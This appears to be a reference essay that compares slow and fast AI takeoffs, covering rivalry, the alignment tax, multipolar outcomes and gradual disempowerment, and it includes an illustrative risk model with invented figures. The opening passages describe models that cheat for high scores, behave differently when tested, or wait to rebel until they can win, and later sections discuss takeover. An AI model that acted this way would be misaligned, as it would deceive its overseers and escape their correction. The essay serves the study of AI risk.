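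Whether the lessons carry over depends on the fault. If a model cheats because its trainers reward high scores, a slightly better model with the same training will probably cheat too, so developers can study the problem early. An AI that waits to rebel until it can win won't do so in a test, but researchers might still find earlier signs, such as a model that behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Continuity makes such signs more likely, but developers have to look for them and take them seriously.

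They may not take them seriously. The forum post compares playing chess with using a calculator. When a much stronger chess player makes an obvious blunder, its author suspects a trap, but never checks a calculator's sums by hand, because the calculator is so much more likely to be right. As AI becomes more capable, people might watch it as they would the chess player, or trust it as they do the calculator. The post leaves open which they would do.

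Gradual progress could encourage trust. Every year in which AI improves without a disaster makes warnings look more alarmist, and a society that depends on AI will be reluctant to stop using it. The author contrasted this with two cases where physicists could name the moment of danger in advance. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, they studied whether it could destroy the Earth. In both cases they concluded that the fear was unfounded. A developer who adds 5 percent to a model's ability every few weeks never reaches an obvious moment to stop and do such a study.

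That is an argument for jumps that people can see coming, since nobody has a reason to do the calculation before a jump that surprises everyone. Developers making gradual progress can also create occasions to check for danger by agreeing on a threshold in advance and stopping when they reach it. The limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 would work like this. Developers who adopted such thresholds could keep the benefit of small steps while examining at least some of them.

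A gradual takeoff may bring small disasters as well as a good record. A reader of Altman's plan argued that these disasters would serve as warnings, leading governments to act and so reducing the pressure to rush. That benefit depends on how people respond, and the accidents of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause only some of their work, and only for weeks.

### Safe AI among unsafe rivals

Finally, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would probably produce several AI systems, which would preserve the balance of power. That would leave more time to work on safety, and if one system suddenly turned against people, others might be able to contain it.

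A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay argued that having several systems makes a slow takeoff worse. Building a safe AI probably means giving up some ability. In a fast takeoff, the first AI would need only enough ability to stop anyone from building an unsafe one, and its strongest opponents would be human. In a slow takeoff, several superintelligences would compete, and some of them would probably be unsafe. The safe ones would have to keep up with rivals that had given up no ability for safety.

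Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff is strictly easier. Some plans work only if takeoff is slow, and others only if it is fast. He thought that few of either would work well in the real world, which is messier than both scenarios. If a plan works in several simple scenarios, we have some reason to hope that it will work in a complicated one. He thought that if every scenario needs its own plan, the plans probably fit the scenarios too closely to be much use.

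The arguments that slow takeoff is safer and that it is more dangerous both depend on how many AIs are competing. They assume that a slow takeoff leads to many competing superintelligences, but speed alone doesn't determine that. The argument that a fast takeoff is safer also assumes that the first AI would be safe. If it weren't, and it had no rivals, only people could threaten it.

How much the rivals matter depends on the *alignment tax*, the extra time and money needed to do a task with a safe AI instead of an unsafe one. At a tax of 1 percent, safe systems could compete with almost anyone. If the safe system needed a hundred times as much computing power, it would probably lose. Byrnes, who used these two figures in his reply to Addison, argued that researchers should try to lower the tax in either kind of takeoff. A low tax makes a careful developer more likely to win if there is a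 single winner, and makes it easier to persuade all the developers to be careful if there are several contenders.

### One gamble or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future the "polarity problem". They think several would probably be safer. In their thought experiment, each new power-seeking AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many AIs survive, about 10 percent of them will be on humanity's side.

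Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity could survive in a world with many superintelligences as long as enough of them were aligned. Even if most were not, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics. But the superintelligences could also fight a long war that nobody wins, with people as something like civilian casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer. On balance they prefer several, and they tell readers who disagree to reverse their recommendations.

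Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many of them must be aligned. If each of a hundred AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least five are aligned is about 98 percent. If five can protect humanity, a hundred AIs are far safer than one. But if humanity needs a third of them on its side, the chance is less than one in a million, and relying on a single AI with a 10 percent chance of being aligned is much safer. With many independent AIs, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10 percent, so having many helps only if that share is enough.

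It also depends on the AIs being independent. Hubinger expected most AI systems to be copies or descendants of a few models, with similar goals. If all hundred came from one model, there would be a 10 percent chance that all were aligned and a 90 percent chance that all were misaligned, which is the same gamble as before, though the chance of lasting conflict might fall if the copies cooperate. So having many contenders helps most when they train their systems differently and when even a minority of aligned systems can defend people.

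The length of the takeoff cancels out of the model of attack and defence and plays no part in the thought experiment. Someone who wants a slow takeoff because it spreads power needs to show that the extra time will let rivals catch up, or else argue directly for more contenders.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control in a gradual takeoff with many competitors, even if AI never jumped in ability and no AI plotted against people. People who worry about one AI seizing power often consider that kind of takeoff safer.

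Their argument starts from the claim that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. Firms make what people want to buy because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, money stops going to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

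Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people in charge may be slower and may eventually go out of business. Governments face similar pressure from other governments. A state that taxes the profits of AI companies no longer depends on what its citizens earn, so it has less reason to listen to them. If AI also runs its police and army, officers can't refuse an order and protesters have less power to force a change.

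Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another, for example by having the state tax AI firms and pay everyone an income, could simply move the problem. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. AI firms could also use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. The economy might look healthy throughout, and people might even become richer, but they would have less and less say in what it produced. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people could no longer afford what they needed to live.

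Making each AI do what its owner wants wouldn't prevent this. A firm's AI might faithfully follow instructions to cut costs, and a ministry's AI might draft the laws ministers asked for. The harm comes from what the firms and ministries have reason to ask for. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have and limiting what AI may decide. But a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, so they expect such limits to work mostly as stopgaps unless countries cooperate.

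This argument depends mainly on competition among the firms and states that use AI, rather than among the companies that build it. A single developer that sold its AI to thousands of rival firms and two hundred governments could set off the whole process. The number of leading AI developers would therefore be a poor measure of the risk.

Duration matters somewhat, because people and firms need time to hand over their work to AI. If a takeoff ended within months with one AI in control of everything, the handover would hardly begin, but nobody would call that outcome safer. If it ended within months without such a takeover, people and firms would face the same pressures to hand over work afterwards, with more capable AI. They would also face them if progress stopped for good at roughly human level. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore gives a strong reason to stay concerned about a slow takeoff,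 but only a weak reason to want a fast one.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintended process involving many AI systems, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. So a society whose workers had lost their bargaining power might look stable for years, then suddenly collapse in a crisis that it would once have survived. Measures of AI ability could stay on trend throughout.

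In *Why do we need social singularity*, a sociological critique of such scenarios, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back, and that in their account society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people who lost their work or influence would organise, and that the conflict could slow, redirect or even reverse the use of AI.

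Jedlička compares society's response to AI to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail, even if its finances were sound. People will likewise act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not they are right, so the upheaval might come before the technology. He calls such a break in social life, brought on by the approach of very powerful AI, a "social singularity". If he is right, smooth progress in AI could still produce an abrupt change in society.

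Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they argue that pressure in one part of society undermines resistance in the others, and that AI could help governments predict protests and stop them early. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, since people have to act while firms and states still need them. A longer takeoff gives people more time to organise, but it also gives firms more time to stop depending on their workers. Jedlička's historical examples show that people have often changed the course of a technology, but not that they will succeed this time. He adds that conflict can itself push events in directions that nobody planned.

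### Does a slow takeoff cause a race?

Many people who fear a slow takeoff think it would lead companies to neglect safety. Addison had long expected a fast takeoff with one winner, but was at least half convinced of the opposite when he wrote the 2021 question. He thought the technical problem would probably be easier if developers had more than one attempt at it. But he thought competition would be harder to manage, because AI companies would have more and more money at stake.

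He imagined that a safe AI would cost 10 percent more than an unsafe one. He thought a few small laboratories might agree to pay that, but the head of a trillion-dollar company would give up a tenth of the budget only under great public pressure, because people who don't protect their budgets rarely get such jobs.

Another forum user, Mauricio, agreed that a slow takeoff makes races more dangerous, because AI that is useful earlier gives more companies a reason to compete. But he didn't see why these companies would have an incentive to ignore safety. At worst, he argued, a slow takeoff would leave them with hardly any economic reason to be careful, and a sufficiently fast takeoff would do the same. He added that companies have reasons to care about safety, since they want products that work and employees who aren't ashamed of them, and a small accident could frighten customers and lead to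 new laws.

Mauricio then suggested ways a slow takeoff might make companies *more* careful. Shareholders who had become very rich might care less about earning a little more, and would have seen clearer evidence of the danger. One developer might also use the extra years and its larger size to build a long lead. Addison replied that this seemed reasonable. Neither had shown that a long takeoff must weaken safety, and their remaining disagreement was over how companies would behave.

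A long takeoff can also reduce slack if the alignment tax is a fixed share of the work, because a careful developer then loses more months to a careless rival the longer the takeoff lasts. A 10 percent tax on time delays the careful developer by 0.6 months in a six-month takeoff, 1.8 months in an eighteen-month one and 4.8 months in a four-year one. A three-month lead would cover the first two delays but not the third. This assumes that both developers start at the same pace and that the leader can't gain on its rival in other ways. If the tax is instead a fixed delay, such as three months of testing before the final system, it reduces the lead by the same amount however long the takeoff lasts.

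A long takeoff can make races worse, but how much worse depends on the tax and the lead. The race models tie safety to the size of the lead and how much the developers mind losing, and they don't include the length of the takeoff. A ten-year takeoff with a leader five years ahead might involve far less pressure to cut corners than a six-month takeoff in which two developers are level.

A fast takeoff can face commercial pressure too. By the autumn of 2026, AI companies already had customers and investors, and their rivals were only months behind, though AI was not yet doing most of the work of AI research. A takeoff that began then would have started during a race, and the rivals would still have been there even if it had finished within six months. A fast takeoff could avoid the pressure only if it started before AI was profitable or left everyone but the leader far behind.

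In a 2023 discussion of Altman's plan, one reader still thought the safest combination was a late start and a *fast* takeoff. A late start would give researchers time to solve the technical problem, and a fast takeoff would give companies less time to compete. Another reader replied that a slower takeoff would bring warnings and better government, which would reduce the pressure to rush. The first agreed that this would happen but didn't expect it to outweigh the extra competition, and declined to give reasons. Nobody yet has the evidence to settle which effect is larger.

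### The arguments side by side

The best reasons to call a slow takeoff safer depend on its duration and continuity. Most reasons to call it more dangerous depend on rivalry, which can be as strong in a short takeoff as in a long one. The main exception is that a longer takeoff prolongs exposure to danger, which is a drawback of duration itself.

The last column of the table supposes that only the variable in the middle column changes.

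| Argument | Variable | Does it still hold if nothing else changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can aim safety work better (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Duration | Yes, if the last systems resemble the ones they can study |
| Wider concern brings in many more researchers (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Duration | Yes, if the takeoff outlasts the time needed to recruit and train them |
| Mainstream researchers share the work (Shlegeris) | Continuity and duration | Partly. Weak systems must show the problems, and people need time to act on them |
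| People face dangerous AI for longer | Duration | Yes for dangers that recur every month, no for dangers that come only with new systems |
| The world changes too much for early plans to work | Duration and adoption | Partly. AI must also transform the economy before it becomes superhuman |
| Developers can fix faults in weaker systems | Continuity | Yes for faults that weaker systems have and developers know how to repair |
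| Uneventful small steps make people complacent | Continuity | Yes, unless developers set thresholds for checks or an accident alarms people |
| Several systems preserve the balance of power and avoid a single point of failure (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Contenders | Yes, if the systems don't share the same faults |
| Safe AI has to compete with unsafe AI | Contenders | Yes, and more strongly if the alignment tax is high |
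| Many AIs are a better gamble than one (Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein) | Contenders | Only if their values are independent and a minority of aligned AIs is enough |
| Firms and states gradually stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Competition among users of AI | Yes, even with one developer |
| Companies cut corners to stay ahead | Slack | Yes, at any speed. A longer takeoff makes it worse if safety costs a fixed share of the time |
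| Starting early is safer | Arrival date | No. Its defenders in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* need an early start to make the takeoff slower |

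## Does the verdict change when only one variable moves?

A long takeoff with many rivals might be dangerous because of its length or because of the rivals. A small model can separate the two by changing one input at a time. The model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. It follows the published arguments about alignment work, exposure and rivalry, but it can't estimate the real risk.

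### Five inputs

The takeoff lasts *D* months and has *n* contenders. Developers spend a share *f* of the time on alignment, and the leader's slack (the delay it can and will spend on safety) adds *S* months of alignment work. Only a share *c* of the lessons carries over to the next system. That leaves *c*(*fD* + *S*) useful months, and

P(alignment fails) = exp(−*c*(*fD* + *S*)/12)

Without any useful work, alignment always fails. Each useful year cuts the chance of failure to about 37 percent of its previous level, so the early months reduce it the most. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to build AGI, similarly assumes that the chance of an aligned AGI rises with research time, but ever more slowly.

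The 12 in the formula sets how productive alignment research is, and it is the most arbitrary number in the model. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Full-time alignment work halves the chance of failure every 8.3 months in the small model, while in Gan's scenario a developer that put all its compute into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months.

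Other catastrophes, such as a war between rivals or terrorists using a model to make a weapon, strike at a rate of 2 percent a year for each contender:

P(other catastrophe) = 1 − exp(−0.02*nD*/12)

The exponential converts a rate into a probability. In Gan's example, a rate of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability is 11 percent, because a catastrophe that has already happened can't happen again. The rates for five contenders over two years add up to 0.2, which gives a probability of 18 percent.

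Humanity has to escape both dangers, so

Total risk = 1 − (1 − P(alignment fails)) × (1 − P(other catastrophe))

Suppose one developer goes through a six-month takeoff, spends half the time on alignment and has three months of slack. If every lesson carries over, it gets six useful months, and alignment fails with probability exp(−0.5), or 61 percent. The chance of a different catastrophe is 1 percent. The chance of avoiding both is 0.39 × 0.99, or about 0.39, so the total risk is about 61 percent.

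In this model, an early arrival date matters only if it changes one of the five inputs, such as the length of the takeoff.

### Six takeoffs

| Takeoff | *D* | *n* | *f* | *S* | *c* | Alignment fails | Other catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, one developer | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 61% | 1% | 61% |
| Long, one developer | 24 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 29% | 4% | 31% |
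| Long, five racing developers | 24 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 82% | 18% | 85% |
| Short, five racing developers | 6 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Long, five developers who agree on safety work | 24 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 37% | 18% | 48% |
| Long, one developer, large jump | 24 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 | 78% | 4% | 79% |

On these figures, a longer takeoff is safer if only the length changes. The risk falls from 61 to 31 percent for one developer, and from 95 to 85 percent for five racing developers. Many people, however, picture a fast takeoff with one developer and a slow one with several that race. The slow takeoff then looks worse, with a risk of 85 percent against 61, but the number of developers, the share of time they spend on alignment and their slack have all changed along with the length.

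This result doesn't come from the invented figure for the productivity of alignment research. If that research were half as productive, the 61, 31 and 85 percent would become 78, 55 and 92 percent, respectively.

Most of the harm from rivalry comes from neglected alignment work. If the five racing developers merged into one that was just as careless and had no slack, the risk over two years would fall only from 85 to 83 percent. If the five stayed separate but agreed to spend half their time on alignment, the risk would fall to 48 percent. A merger helps much more if the merged developer is also more careful.

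Each variable's share of the difference between 31 and 85 percent depends on the order in which the variables change. Going from one developer to five adds 10 points if nothing else changes, but 3 points if the developers already neglect alignment and have no slack. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows the same dependence on order in explaining why three competing developers face a 75 percent risk and three coordinating ones only 6 percent. The competing developers are trying to win a commercial prize, and each ignores the danger its speed creates for its rivals. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap if it is the first change, but 39 percent if the developers already take the danger to their rivals into account.

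A jump makes the long takeoff with one developer much more dangerous, because only a fifth of the lessons carry over. The risk rises to 79 percent, which is higher than in the short takeoff without a jump. The takeoff would have to last more than five years for the risk to fall back to 61 percent, and no takeoff would be long enough to bring it down to 31 percent, because the danger of other catastrophes keeps accumulating. Extra time still helps, since a six-month takeoff with the same jump carries a risk of 91 percent.

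The model weights every month of alignment work equally, which probably undervalues slack. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a burst of safety progress in the weeks or months after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system and enlist its help. If a month of slack at that point produced as much progress as three ordinary months, the risk in the short takeoff with one developer would fall from 61 to 37 percent.

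### When a longer takeoff is worse

A longer takeoff does eventually raise the risk, even if nothing else changes. For five racing developers with no slack, *f* is 0.1 and the rate of other catastrophes is also 0.1 a year. Both formulas then contain the same quantity, *y* = exp(−0.1*D*/12). The chance of escaping an alignment failure is 1 − *y*, the chance of escaping the other catastrophes is *y*, and the chance of escaping both is

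*y*(1 − *y*)

This is largest when *y* is one half, which happens after

*D* = 12 × ln 2 / 0.1 ≈ 83 months

Lengthening the takeoff to about seven years lowers the risk, and lengthening it further raises the risk. The risk is 75 percent even at the best length.

In general, a slightly longer takeoff lowers the risk as long as

*cf* × (odds that alignment fails) > 0.02*n*

The left side is what more alignment work gains, and the right side is the cost of more exposure. Alignment work gains less and less as the odds of failure fall, so the cost eventually wins:

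| Length of takeoff | One developer with three months of slack | Five racing developers | Five developers who agree on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 95% | 79% |
| 2 years | 31% | 85% | 48% |
| 4 years | 17% | 78% | 42% |
| 7 years | 15% | 75% | 52% |
| 10 years | 19% | 77% | 63% |
| 15 years | 26% | 83% | 78% |

The five careful developers reach their turning point earliest, after about three and a half years, because they finish most of the useful alignment work sooner. After that, more time mainly adds exposure to danger, and by year fifteen they are hardly safer than the racers. That result depends on the assumption that the danger from each developer never falls. If governments used the time to control weapons and secure the models, the turning point would come later.

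*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* contains a similar trade-off. In an 18-month takeoff, the safety knowledge gained from one more month lowers the accumulated danger by about 11 points, while the extra month of exposure adds back less than 3. (The points measure the accumulated rate of catastrophe, not its probability.) In a 9-month takeoff, the extra month of exposure adds more than 6, because the model spreads the same total danger over fewer months. If safety research produced no knowledge, every extra month would increase the accumulated danger.

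Very productive research can also make a long takeoff unnecessary. If alignment work in the small model were twelve times as productive, the single developer would face a 1 percent risk in a six-month takeoff and a 4 percent risk in a two-year one. Bostrom likewise finds that very fast safety progress favours an early launch. He finds that very slow progress favours one too, because he counts the people who die of disease and old age while the launch is delayed. The small model leaves those deaths out.

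### Can anyone move one variable?

Critics can object that nobody can go from a six-month takeoff to a two-year one while the number of rivals, the slack and the care that developers take all stay the same. If slow takeoffs nearly always come with fierce rivalry, 85 percent is the relevant figure for a slow takeoff, and the 31 percent for a slow takeoff with one careful developer applies to a case that would rarely occur.

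Published models give this objection some support. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the number of developers helps to determine the length of the takeoff:

| Racing developers | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 14.6 months | 81% |

More rivals make each developer race harder, so the takeoff gets shorter. If this is right, the number of rivals and the length of the takeoff do move together, but in the opposite direction from the usual picture, where a slow takeoff brings many rivals. The table assumes that extra developers don't add danger at a given speed. Without that assumption, the total risk still rises with their number.

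Practical strategies also change several things at once. In Greenblatt's plans, more political will brings both more time and more careful work, so the gap between a 7 percent risk under Plan A and 75 percent with almost no safety effort doesn't isolate the effect of time. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios, the group wants several companies in several countries to scale up slowly and to be open about everything except their models' weights. That would change the length of the takeoff, the number of contenders and the incentive to cut corners, and open research might also help lessons carry over.

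Bostrom warns that nobody can change only the date of superintelligence, so he doesn't draw policy recommendations from his own timing models. Besides delaying it, a pause might drive the work underground or into military programmes, lead to a strong control apparatus and a more totalitarian future, or prolong the danger from existing AI. Efforts to bring about a pause could also intensify competition between countries.

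### Forecasting and choosing

How much these links matter depends on whether someone is forecasting a takeoff or choosing a policy. A forecaster estimating how dangerous slow takeoffs tend to be should count everything that usually comes with them. Someone choosing a policy should count only what their action would change. That includes an effect on rivalry if the action would cause it, but not if slowness and rivalry merely have a common cause.

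Suppose AI is either easy or hard to improve. If it is easy, one developer completes the takeoff in six months, and the risk is 61 percent. If it is hard, the takeoff lasts two years, five developers keep up with each other and race, and the risk is 85 percent. In this example, a forecaster who learns that the takeoff will be slow should worry more. But if a government can add a year without changing anything else, the risk falls in both cases, from 61 to 39 percent if AI is easy to improve and from 85 to 81 percent if it is hard.

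Slowing down can also create the rivalry. Suppose a developer that is alone in front slows its takeoff from six months to two years, which lets four rivals catch up and uses up its slack. If all five then race, the risk rises from 61 to 85 percent. If they all spend half their time on alignment, it falls to 48 percent, and if they spend about a third, it stays about the same. So the objection doesn't show that slowing is bad even when it brings in rivals, because the effect on risk depends on how careful all five would be.

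A comparison with other things fixed is still useful, because the 31 percent measures the effect of time alone and the other rows show how much a side effect could take away. But a policymaker who relied only on the 31 percent would often expect too much. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their speed. Because they respond by racing faster, the risk falls only to 66 percent.

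The same paper compares two ways of requiring more safety work. If every developer must put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, but can still choose its speed, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. If a common rule also sets their speed, the risk falls to 4 percent. The figures are illustrative, but a government could adopt either policy, and the comparison includes the developers' reactions instead of holding everything else fixed.

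Who acts also matters. In the same model, one of three developers cuts its capability research almost to nothing, and the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. This lowers the risk to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the developers could achieve if all three followed the rule. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement of July, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. According to UA.News, Amodei said in November that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. Anthropic's own six-week delay and such a law would change different variables, even if the law also added six weeks.

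ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies this approach to a US slowdown. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. If American companies held new models back for six months before release, Chinese companies would have six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the US lead, though the article doesn't expect them to eliminate it. Many people assume that China would continue at about the same pace and take the lead, so they overestimate how much either policy would reduce the US lead.

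The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, its authors give this plan or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent. Suppose the risk without the plan is 45 percent, which is Greenblatt's guess for Plan D, though his figure covers only AI takeover and so isn't exactly comparable to Kokotajlo's. A forecaster would then put the overall risk at 39 to 44 percent, since the plan probably won't happen. Someone who could choose the plan would instead compare 15 percent with 45 percent.

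Hardly anyone can simply choose such an agreement, though; most people can only campaign for one, and may fail. On these figures, a campaign that raised the chance of an agreement by five percentage points would lower the overall risk by 1.5 points. It would be worth running only if its side effects, such as the stronger competition between countries that Bostrom fears, raised the risk by less than that.
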